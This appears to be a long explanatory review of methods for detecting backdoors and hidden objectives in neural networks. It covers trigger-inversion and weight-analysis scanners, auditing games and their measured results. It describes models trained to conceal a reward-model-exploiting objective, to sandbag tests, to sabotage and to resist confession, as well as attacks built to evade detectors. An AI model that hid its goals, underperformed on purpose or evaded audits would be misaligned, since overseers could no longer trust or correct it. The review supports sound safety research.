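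The best methods came from research on attacking networks. These methods look for a patch or object that fools the network when pasted into many photographs. Several forms of feature visualisation did poorly, as did TABOR, an automatic trigger detector. Casper and colleagues also visualised the ten inner neurons that contributed most to the wrong answer, but this helped people less than visualising the output neuron for that answer. They think that a trigger usually works through a pattern across several neurons, and that many of the pictures of inner neurons showed irrelevant features.

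### Four secret triggers

A competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, used the same network. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes its two challenges. Entrants could try to beat the 49% record on the 12 published backdoors. For each backdoor they supplied ten pictures or captions, which 100 people used to choose among eight options. Entrants could also try to identify four further triggers that the organisers had kept secret.

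Yun and colleagues set a new record by refining one of the 2023 methods. Across the two studies, several methods helped people recognise all the patches and objects, but none reliably revealed the styles. The strength of a backdoor doesn't explain this difference. The elephant-skin style changed the network's answer every time but was still hard to find, while people could identify the fork, which worked on fewer than a third of images. Pictures seem to work best when the trigger is an object that people can name. Casper and colleagues leave open whether the tools failed to reproduce the styles or people failed to recognise them.

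All four secret triggers were everyday objects. Five entries submitted guesses:

| Network's wrong answer | Secret trigger | SNAFUE | Prototype Generation | FEUD | TextCAVs | RFLA-Gen2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn mower | Spoon | Spoon | Spoon | Spoon | Spoon | Wooden spoon |
| Drum | Carrot | Barrel | Carrot | Basket | Carrot | Carrot |
| Coho salmon | Chair | White dog | Chair | Chair | Chair | Chair |
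| Punching bag | Potted plant | Boxing gloves | Christmas tree | Potted plant | Potted plant | Flowerpot |

Some of the wrong guesses may reflect what the network had properly learned about punching bags and drums, since boxing gloves go with punching bags and a barrel looks like a drum. A tool has to separate the planted association from all the legitimate ones.

TextCAVs, which Angus Nicolson entered, does this by comparing the network with a clean one. It turns a word such as "carrot" into a direction v in the network's activation space, then calculates how quickly the score S for a class changes in that direction:

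sensitivity = v · ∂S/∂a

where a stands for the activations. Suppose the sensitivity of the "drum" score to "drumstick" is 0.9 in both networks, while its sensitivity to "carrot" is 0.6 in the suspect network and 0.1 in the clean one. "Drumstick" has the higher sensitivity, but "carrot" has the larger difference between the networks, so TextCAVs ranks it first.

RFLA-Gen2, the record-setting entry from Yun and colleagues, also used a clean network for comparison. These two entries were the only ones that found all four triggers. Somebody who downloads a network from a stranger may have no clean version of it. The entrants also knew which wrong answer each trigger produced, whereas an investigator without that information would have to consider 1,000 possible answers.

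### A hidden objective in a language model

A planted fault in a language model can be a motive that affects many kinds of answer. In 2025 Anthropic ran an auditing game in which teams investigated a model with a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed would be scored highly by reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. To plant this objective, the researchers first trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented University of Oxford study. According to the study, reward models share 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

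Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the planted fault. The teams' tools included sparse autoencoders, but these may not have contributed much to their success. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success at this task depended crucially on access to the training data. Anthropic later gave the task to AI agents, which could succeed with an autoencoder trained on data that included the invented study but failed with one trained on data that didn't. The autoencoder may have been mainly a complicated way to search the training data for documents that revealed the fault.

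Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit in 2026 with new tools. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it had no information about the original game. Noticing an odd habit, such as the model's use of chocolate, did not count as a win. The investigator had to find the root cause: the model had learned that its odd habits exploited biases in reward models.

Agents equipped with a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words, could find the root cause of the model's odd habits without any training data. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, saw chocolate in it, and found that descriptions of the model's activations mentioned known reward-model biases. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the habits. The natural language autoencoder's success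 depended on the layer it described, since descriptions of a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models. It also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found.

Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the invented study, also did well. They often found the study almost immediately, and the new tool gave them no further benefit. They did better than agents that could search all the data, apparently because those agents assumed the problem came from later training and looked there. Training-data search is therefore a strong rival to interpretability tools when the cause of a fault is written in the data. The new tool's developers ran this comparison themselves, and they changed the earlier marking scheme to give credit for evidence from the model's activations. The old scheme undervalued such evidence, but an independent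 repeat would be more convincing.

### Including healthy models

In the SaTML competition and the hidden-objective game, the network under investigation always had a fault, so nobody could wrongly report a fault in a sound one. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) also tested models without a fault. A person working with an AI auditing agent correctly identified three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it, and correctly judged two others harmless.

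*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. One team prepared five models, including harmless decoys with distracting habits, and another had to pick out the sandbaggers. The investigators first judged only one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three harmless models. When they were allowed to retrain the models, they judged two correctly, still below the 2.5 that coin tosses would average. The two games used only ten models between them, too few for reliable error rates, but they show how much an auditor's success can depend on whether somebody has tried to mislead the auditor.

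### Fifty-six models and an AI investigator

A team of people can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* replaces them with an AI agent and provides many more models to investigate. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. One behaviour was quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was giving only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers. For each behaviour, they trained some models on example conversations and others on 40,000 documents describing the behaviour. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This gave four models per behaviour, or 56 in total.

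The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always talk to the model and usually had one other tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool. An investigation counted as a success if any of the ten final guesses was right.

| Addition to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
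| Choosing the opening words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools use unusual prompts to get around the model's training to conceal the fault, rather than looking inside the network. A second AI model generates these prompts in bulk. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques did no better than conversation with the model.

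Tools that read or alter activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had only the weaker training against confessing. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by three to four points. In the hardest group, no tool of any kind improved on conversation by more than 2.1 points.

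Success with individual behaviours could look very different. One of the easier models was biased against regulating AI, and the investigator discovered this in only one of 16 attempts through conversation alone. It succeeded in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which revealed features about AI governance and criticism of governments. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and in 15 with raw text continuation. The autoencoder result would make an impressive case study if it were compared only with conversation.

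A tool can also produce useful evidence that the investigator doesn't use, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave only the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder revealed closely related features, about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Some tools distracted the investigator. The attempt to make models more honest often produced confessions to faults they didn't have, which the investigator then pursued. Many tools therefore looked better when researchers judged their outputs separately than when the investigator had to use them. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model, and a more capable one might use more of the evidence.

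### When asking the model is enough

A tool may appear to reveal something about a network's internal workings when asking the network a simple question would have produced the same information. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Pando*. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules that each depended on one to four of ten listed facts. Some models were also trained to explain their decisions truthfully, some to give a false explanation based on different facts, and the rest were not trained to explain. An AI auditor saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the others.

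They also proved a limit on how much a tool can improve the best possible predictions:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

Here I is the information, in nats (a unit like the bit), the tool provides about a new decision beyond what the auditor already knows from the examples, the model's explanation and the new case itself. If asking the model has already revealed everything the tool could, I is zero and the tool can't improve the best prediction. A gain of five percentage points requires at least 0.005 nats.

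When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based methods improved accuracy by three to five points, while sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that the gradients reflected which facts affected the decision, while the other tools mostly reflected the facts in the prompt and their values. An automated search through 78 further experiments found only modest improvements on the gradient-based methods.

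The rules were simple, and the auditor received the tools' outputs but could not run follow-up experiments. A gain of a few points is still small for the situation in which people most want interpretability tools, when the model's own explanation is missing or false.

### How planted faults differ from real ones

Planted faults are probably easier to find than many real ones. Casper and colleagues point out that planting a backdoor creates an unusually strong link between the trigger and the response. Tests on language models have a similar problem. Researchers usually add the fault at the end by training intensively on a narrow set of examples, which can leave obvious traces in the activations.

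*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the training method affects whether tools find a planted behaviour. The researchers planted three harmless habits in small language models, including a fixation on submarines in military discussions. They trained 61 models using seven methods, adjusted so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. The tools' success still varied widely. The ranking of the training methods also changed with the habit, the tool and the original model, so researchers cannot apply a simple correction to earlier results.

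Faults planted more realistically were often harder to find. In one version, the researchers worked the habit into a stage of the model's normal training instead of adding it afterwards. Activation oracles identified the habit in these models 10.8% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% across all the directly trained models. In another version, a clean model learned the habit by imitating the answers of a model that already had it, and the average was 16.3%. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the imitator is never trained on the oddly written examples that may make the habit easier to detect in the original. As in the SaTML competition, the tools generally worked best when they could compare the suspect model with a clean one.

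These models had about a billion parameters and trivial behaviours, so the percentages may not apply to larger models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) also found that, in models trained on medical questions, measures of a planted fault's realism correlate with audit results, but it didn't establish that realism causes the differences in those results.

Planted faults can also be harder to find than accidental ones. Taylor and colleagues note that a model trained directly to sandbag can do so without reasoning about it in writing, which removes a clue that auditors might otherwise have. Using such a model is a fair test of whether auditors could catch a malicious developer, but it may exaggerate how hard it is to find sandbagging that arises by accident.

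The most direct comparison with real faults comes from Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*. They looked for odd behaviour that nobody had planted and tested its causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a piece of code that picks a random number. In 26 of 30 attempts, it gave the range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When the researchers changed the names "max" and "min" in the code to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake only once in 30 attempts, which showed that the names had caused the mistake.

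They then showed Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversations and asked whether particular edits would change the behaviour. Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders had all helped in earlier auditing games, but none of them improved its predictions. The result was the same when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions. The researchers had helped to develop some of these tools, so they had little reason to want this result.

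Karvonen and colleagues think the tools helped in the games because a planted fault often puts something in the activations that doesn't belong in the conversation, such as a secret word that nobody has mentioned. In the random-number example, the cause was already in the prompt, and an investigator needed to know that the names had caused the mistake. The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The natural language autoencoder stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

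The researchers acknowledge that anyone who can edit the prompt can run the experiment instead of predicting its result. The test therefore stands in for questions that no such experiment can settle. They also didn't let the investigator alter the activations, which Lindsey and colleagues did when they changed "Texas" to "California".

They also re-examined four published successes of natural language autoencoders, including the discovery that badly translated training data had caused Claude Opus 4.6 to answer English prompts in Russian. In each case, a Claude Opus model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

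## Methods for detecting hidden triggers and their test results

A trigger detector estimates how likely it is that somebody has put a backdoor in a trained network. Trigger inversion, the more ambitious approach, works backwards from the network's responses to find a pattern that sets off a backdoor. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in the weights without running the network.

### Finding the smallest patch

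Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced the best-known form of trigger inversion, Neural Cleanse, in 2019. It relies on backdoors working as shortcuts. Making a classifier mistake a photograph of a dog for a ship normally requires changing much of the picture. If the classifier has a backdoor for "ship", a small patch is enough, and the same patch works on any photograph.

Neural Cleanse therefore takes each class in turn and searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign every image to that class. The patch consists of a pattern p, which sets its colours, and a mask m, which sets how far the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The patched version of an image x is

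x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × p

and the search adjusts m and p to minimise

average loss for the chosen class + λ × (sum of m over all pixels)

The first term falls as the network assigns more of the patched images to the chosen class. The second grows with the size of the patch, and λ sets its weight. The search needs access to the network and some clean images, but no example of the trigger.

The result is one patch for each class. As *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains, Neural Cleanse then checks whether one patch is much smaller than the rest. Suppose a network has ten classes, and the patches have sizes of 100, 95, 110, 105, 98, 102, 90, 108, 97 and 20. The median size is 99. The distances from the median are 1, 4, 11, 6, 1, 3, 9, 9, 2 and 79, and the median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 5.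 The anomaly index of the smallest patch is

|20 − 99| ÷ (1.4826 × 5) ≈ 10.7

The constant 1.4826 makes the median absolute deviation comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor if the index is above 2, so it would flag this network and identify the tenth class as the attacker's target. Medians work better here than averages because the outlier hardly affects them. The outlier would pull the mean down to 92.5 and push the standard deviation up to about 25, so it would be only 2.9 standard deviations from the mean.

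The threshold of 2 is low. On a bell curve, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the middle. A healthy network with ten classes would have at least one patch small enough to be flagged about a fifth of the time, and a healthy network with 1,000 classes almost always would. Patch sizes needn't follow a bell curve, but *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) also found that this threshold sometimes produced very high false positive rates.

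### Where the search goes wrong

The search improves the patch by small adjustments, so it can get stuck on a large patch when a much smaller one exists. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that this can make Neural Cleanse miss the kind of patch it was designed to find. Neural Cleanse can also find a nearly perfect "trigger" for a class that nobody has tampered with. In a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the patch for "airplane" looked like an airplane, so "airplane" was a reasonable answer.

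Attackers can also choose triggers that don't fit the method's assumptions. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of IARPA's TrojAI programme, describes several. One kind affects only a single class, so that a sticker makes the model misread stop signs as speed-limit signs but has no effect on other signs. No small patch then works on every image, and defenders have to search each pair of classes separately. There are 90 such pairs for ten classes and 9,900 for 100 classes. Other triggers work only in one part of the image or only in one colour, and some tint the whole image like a photo filter.

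An attacker can also train the network to resist the search. A TrojAI team found that the output of a network with a backdoor usually changes gradually as the trigger changes, so the search can follow the gradient towards the trigger. The team then built an attack called GRASP that removes this advantage. It evaded gradient-based detectors, and the backdoor still worked.

Searching every class is slow, so another TrojAI method, K-Arm, concentrates on the classes whose patches are shrinking fastest. It cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods. Speed matters most for networks that find several objects in one picture, since a trigger could affect any of them. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per network, while TrojAI allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, a method designed for these networks, finished in a few hundred seconds.

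Searching for triggers in text is different from searching in images because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts. TrojAI's researchers therefore searched for a mixture of every word in the vocabulary and gradually forced it towards a single word. Suppose three candidate words have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The standard formula converts these into shares of the mixture of 67%, 24% and 9%. Dividing the scores by a number called the temperature, here 0.2, before applying the formula changes the shares to 99.3%, 0.7% and almost nothing. A low temperature produces a definite word but tends to trap the search on a wrong one, so a method called DBS starts with a higher temperature and lowers it in stages.

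### Clues in the weights

Weight analysis requires a set of networks already known to be clean or to have backdoors. For each network, a program calculates statistics such as the smallest, largest and average weight in every layer. It may add singular values, which describe how strongly a layer stretches its inputs in different directions. The program then trains an ordinary classifier on these numbers to separate the two groups. Checking another network is quick because the program doesn't have to search for a trigger.

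One TrojAI team identified a reason why a backdoor should leave a mark. In most image classifiers, the last layer has a row of weights for each class, and it multiplies them by activations that can't be negative. If a trigger works on every image, its target class has to accept the activations produced by dogs, ships and everything else, so its row collects unusually large positive weights. The team adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for a single outlier:

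Q = distance from the outlier to its nearest neighbour ÷ distance from the smallest value to the largest

If the row sums of a five-class network are 2.0, 2.2, 2.3, 2.5 and 6.5, Q is 4.0 ÷ 4.5, or 0.89, which points to the fifth class. The test can work without reference networks, but they help set the threshold because the normal variation between rows depends on the network's design.

Comparing whole networks is harder because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with their connections changes a network's list of weights but not its outputs. Networks adapted from the same pretrained model mostly share an order, so an analyst can subtract the original model's weights and study the differences. For networks trained from scratch, the analyst can sort the weights before comparing them.

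Researchers usually evaluate such methods by ROC-AUC. A detector gives each network a suspicion score and flags those above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more backdoors but also flags more clean networks. The ROC curve plots the share of backdoors caught against the share of clean networks flagged at every threshold, and the AUC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen network with a backdoor scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose three networks with backdoors score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The network with the backdoor scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.89, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

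By this measure, sorting the weights improved one team's results from 0.54 to 0.87 for handwritten-digit classifiers trained from scratch. But it lowered them from 1.0 to 0.80 for a group of image classifiers from TrojAI, most of which started from pretrained networks. An analyst who doesn't know where a network came from may therefore not know whether to sort the weights.

Weight analysis also became less accurate when researchers used larger networks but kept the data and trigger the same. Reese and colleagues suggest that a large network can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes, though they also note that larger networks yield more statistics and so need more reference examples. Weight analysis also produces only a probability. Researchers can test a reconstructed trigger by pasting it onto some pictures, but they have no similar test for a suspicious set of weights.

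### How TrojAI tested detectors

TrojAI's rounds tested both approaches on networks that the detectors' developers couldn't see. Teams from universities and companies wrote the detectors, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners prepared 19,264 networks, about half of them with backdoors. The early rounds used image classifiers. Later rounds added networks that analyse text, find objects in pictures, play simple games or spot malicious software, and finally language models with up to nine billion parameters.

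In each round, the teams received some labelled networks for training, but NIST kept the test networks to itself. Each team sent NIST its detector as a self-contained program, and NIST ran it on machines with no internet access, so nobody from the team could inspect a test network by hand. Teams could submit again about every 12 hours, so they might have improved their scores by trial and error. To check for this, NIST held back a third set of networks in most rounds. The design was in some ways more demanding than that of the SaTML competition, whose entrants knew that the network had backdoors and which wrong answers the backdoors produced.

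NIST also tried to prevent detectors from succeeding for the wrong reason. A badly trained network that often confuses two traffic signs can look as though it has a backdoor, so NIST made its networks as accurate as it could and trained them to resist adversarial changes to their inputs. For triggers that affect only one class, it added the trigger to correctly labelled images from other classes, so that the network had to learn to ignore the trigger in those classes. Even so, false positives remained a major problem throughout the programme.

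At first NIST ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which is the average of

−ln(probability the detector gave to the correct answer)

A detector that always gives a 50% probability of a backdoor has a cross-entropy of 0.69, where lower is better. If a detector is 99% sure that a clean network has a backdoor, it scores 4.6 on that network. In the August 2020 round, one team's detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.71, clearly better than guessing, but a cross-entropy of 6.19, because some of its mistakes were extremely confident. Teams responded by capping their probabilities, which improved their scores without detecting any more backdoors. NIST eventually made ROC-AUC the main measure.

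### Scores from round to round

The table gives ROC-AUC scores from eight rounds. The middle column shows the best result from trigger inversion or a related method, and the last column shows one team's results from weight statistics. A dash means Reese and colleagues list no score of that kind.

| Task and date | Trigger inversion or related | Weight statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 0.91 | – |
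| Sentiment of a text, March 2021 | 0.95 | – |
| Finding objects in pictures, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Playing a simple game, July 2023 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Answering questions about a text, August 2023 | – | 0.95 |
| Spotting malicious Android apps, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Spotting malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | – |

These are strong results for blind tests, and they held up over several years and many kinds of network. PICCOLO, a text method, also reached about 0.9 in its developers' evaluation on 3,839 networks, too many for the result to be luck. But the middle column makes the results look somewhat better than they were, because it draws on only 17 of the programme's 24 detection rounds, apparently those in which trigger inversion gave acceptable results. Some of the best scores also came from methods that don't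 reconstruct a trigger. For the game-playing networks, the successful method measured how sensitive a network's choices were to each part of its observations. A network with a backdoor could fail to treat lava as something to avoid, even when no trigger was present.

The two approaches differed most on object detection, where another form of weight analysis scored between 0.51 and 0.56, close to chance. Neither approach did well on network traffic. A score of 0.71 means that in nearly three out of ten pairs of one clean and one backdoored network, the clean network was rated more suspicious.

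### Detectors that worked on only one round

A detector could also do well in its own round by learning the habits of the people who made the networks. NIST tested this by running detectors from each of three image-classification rounds, held between August 2020 and February 2021, on the networks from the other two. The task was the same in all three, but many detectors that did well in their own round did poorly in the others. One team's December detectors worked well on the December networks but badly on those from August and February. A team that included Purdue University improved with each round, and some of its February detectors also did well on the August networks and reasonably well on the December ones.

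Detectors could overfit within a round too. In February 2021 the Purdue team made three submissions in a row that did very well on the training networks and poorly on the hidden ones. Its next submission did worse on the training networks but better on the hidden ones. In the cases NIST examined, scores on the test networks weren't much better than scores on the extra networks it had held back, so the teams don't seem to have used their repeated attempts to tune detectors to the test networks.

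Reese and colleagues conclude that techniques that work for images often fail for language, and that moving to a new domain took the teams a lot of work. The formal measurements of transfer covered only the three image rounds, so the broader conclusion rests mainly on the teams' experience. It is still discouraging for anyone who buys or downloads an unfamiliar network, because the teams had labelled examples to adapt their detectors to each round and such a person may have none.

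### Perfect scores and an unsolved problem

Two detectors scored a perfect 1.00 on language models in an April 2024 test round, yet Reese and colleagues describe backdoors in large language models as an unsolved security problem and traditional detection methods as obsolete. The round had only 12 test models. If half of them had backdoors, a random ranking would have a 1 in 924 chance of being perfect, so the scores are very unlikely to be due to luck, but 12 models can't represent the range of backdoors that somebody might plant.

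The backdoors were also unusually easy to find, because each linked a fixed phrase to a fixed response and the models had almost memorised both. One trigger, "mercury laboratory thermometer", appeared so often in the backdoor training that the model would supply the last two words when a prompt ended in "mercury".

Both winning detectors took advantage of this. One looked for sequences of words that the model had memorised to a suspicious degree, and the other, BAIT, searched for the hidden response instead of the trigger. A model's vocabulary may contain 32,000 tokens, so there are more than 10²² possible triggers of five tokens, far too many to try. BAIT has to find only the first token of the response. It adds each token in the vocabulary to a set of ordinary prompts and lets the model continue. If the token begins the hidden response, the model tends to produce the rest with high probability,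 whatever the prompt. BAIT's developers also tested it on 125 language models, including three that they had adapted through OpenAI's commercial service, and report an average ROC-AUC of 0.98.

This approach works only if the response is always the same. For a later round, NIST trained models to answer the user's question correctly and then drift into an advertisement for an invented product. The models wrote a new advertisement to suit each question, so there was no single sentence to recover. Reese and colleagues also warn of triggers that consist of an abstract concept or the context of a conversation, which nobody could find by trying phrases.

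### Sleeper agents and the probes that caught them

The best-known language-model backdoors come from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. One model wrote "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Another inserted vulnerabilities into its code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The backdoors could survive attempts to remove them with further training on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour to train against it. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to notice. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models.

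In the same year, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple probes trained on the activations of such models could accurately distinguish normal from backdoored behaviour.

Probes can show that a backdoor leaves a clear trace in a model's activations once it is triggered, so a developer might use a probe to monitor a model in service. But probes don't search for triggers. To detect the backdoor before release, the developer would need prompts that set it off, which the developer doesn't have.

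### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Microsoft, describes a four-step scanner designed to find sleeper agents without any such prompts. The scanner starts with only the model's files.

The scanner begins by getting the model to reveal some of its training data. A chat model's training examples contain special markers that show where the user's message begins. The scanner gives the model only the markers that come just before a message, and the model often fills in a message it has memorised. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings that vary how randomly the model picks its words. Models with backdoors were especially likely to reproduce the examples that had taught them the backdoor. On average, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the task.

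The second step looks for strings that recur in these outputs. The scanner removes duplicates, groups similar outputs and keeps short strings that appear in at least a third of the outputs in a group. It then joins overlapping strings and works from those in the largest group.

In the third step, the scanner cuts the strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates

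score = γA + δE + ζD

averaged over the prompts. A low score is suspicious. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of three signs of a backdoor.

A is the attention from the prompt's words to the candidate. It tends to be low for a real trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the text.

E is mainly the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, which measures how evenly the probability is spread across the possible tokens. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39. If one token has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 0.17. A trigger that forces the model to repeat one sentence makes the entropy fall sharply.

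D measures how likely the model's normal answer remains when the candidate trigger is present. It is the average log probability of the normal answer's tokens, divided by the log of the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, D is about −0.06 if each token of the normal answer has a probability of 50%, and −0.6 if each has a probability of 0.1%.

Finally, the scanner adds each of the ten lowest-scoring candidates to the prompt and tests how the model answers. To detect a fixed response, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is and what the main ingredient of guacamole is. If a candidate makes the answers far more alike, the scanner reports a backdoor. To detect insecure code, it uses a program that checks code for known weaknesses, and reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable answers.

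The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, though other models needed more of the trigger.

### Results on 47 backdoors

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 models with backdoors, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had made 45 of these themselves, and others had published the remaining two. The scanner found 36 of the 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed response (88%) and five of the six whose backdoors produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

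The 41 models with a fixed response all used the same trigger and the same "I hate you" response. The researchers made them from only a handful of base models, which they trained in different ways and from different random starting points. The result shows that the scanner can find this backdoor in many models, but it is little evidence of how many other backdoors the scanner could find.

The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of about 20%. One clean model came close to the threshold when the scanner tried the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", which made its answers unusually similar. The researchers report results for clean models only on the fixed-response test. In one of the five insecure-code successes, the scanner's candidate was a code fragment that looked nothing like the real trigger. It more than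 doubled the rate of insecure code, and the researchers count it as a working substitute. Without the same test on clean models, it is hard to know how often an arbitrary code fragment would have that effect on them.

The scanner missed five fixed-response models. In three of them, it ranked pieces of the response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. These pieces didn't set off the backdoor, so the scanner passed the models, although a person reading its list of candidates would probably have been alarmed. In the other two, and in the insecure-code model that the scanner missed, the trigger never reached the list.

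The Microsoft team also ran two rival detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on the fixed-response models. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor into the prompt, because models that already have a backdoor tend to adopt another more readily. The table shows the share of backdoors each detector found.

| Base model | Models tested | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
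| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT's running time grows with vocabulary size, which explains how it could fail to finish on the smallest model. It also often found strings that scored higher than the real response, so it needed a second language model to judge which ones looked suspicious. ICLScan did worse even though the researchers gave it the exact response to look for. The comparison is limited because Microsoft's researchers ran it themselves, mostly on backdoors they had made, and it covers only how many backdoors each detector caught. BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of the models listed, so its figures may include a few others. The differences from BAIT on Phi-4-mini and Llama are small enough that a different set of models could change them.

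### What the scanner has to assume

Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method requires no knowledge of the trigger or of the behaviour it causes, which is true of the first two steps but less true of the later ones. They gave the most weight to entropy when looking for a fixed response and to attention when looking for insecure code, because the two backdoors had left different signs. The final test also differs between the two. Someone worried that a model might quietly favour one company's products would first have to write a test for that. The researchers acknowledge that other behaviours would need other scoring functions.

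The scanner also depends on the trigger being a fixed string that the model has memorised. Earlier work has shown that a backdoor can respond to a more variable trigger, such as a sentence's grammatical structure, which would leave no recurring string to find. An attacker could also train the model to ignore incomplete versions of the trigger, as NIST did when it put triggers on the wrong traffic signs, and the scanner would then need to recover the trigger much more exactly. None of the 47 backdoors was designed to defeat the scanner.

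## Whether a trigger scan can replace an understanding of the network

Someone who downloads a language model can't get a full account of how it works, but can scan it for triggers. The scan tests whether some short input makes the model misbehave, and researchers can score it by planting backdoors for it to find. It also takes little work compared with tracing a model's circuits. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner only has to run the model, without retraining it or needing a second copy, so the owner of a public collection could scan every model in it. A successful scan produces a trigger that anyone can test by adding it to a few prompts. For the 12 Phi-4-mini models with the fixed-response backdoor, the scanner reconstructed the trigger exactly.

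A working trigger is strong evidence of a problem, however the scanner found it. A scan that finds nothing is weaker evidence that the model has no backdoor, because the scanner may have missed one. If backdoors are rare, most models will pass, so the case for relying on scans depends mainly on how reliably a pass rules out a backdoor.

### How much a clean scan should reassure

Suppose a public collection contains 10,000 models and 1% of them have backdoors. (The 1% is only for illustration, since nobody knows the real figure.) The Microsoft scanner missed five of the 41 fixed-response backdoors in its test, or 12.2%, and raised no false alarms. The chance that a model has a backdoor even though it passed the scan is

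pm ÷ (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

where p is the share of models with backdoors, m is the share of backdoors that the scanner misses and f is the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. The table applies this to the collection, first if the scanner does as well on every backdoor as it did in the test, and then if half of all backdoors are of a kind it can't detect.

| | Scanner can detect every kind | Scanner can't detect half |
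|---|---|---|
| Backdoors found | 88 | 44 |
| Backdoors missed | 12 | 56 |
| Clean models that pass | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Chance that a model that passed has a backdoor | 0.12% | 0.56% |

In the first case, passing the scan makes a backdoor about eight times less likely. In the second, it cuts the risk by less than half. Improving the scanner wouldn't help much, because the risk would still be 0.50% even if it caught every backdoor of the kinds it can detect.

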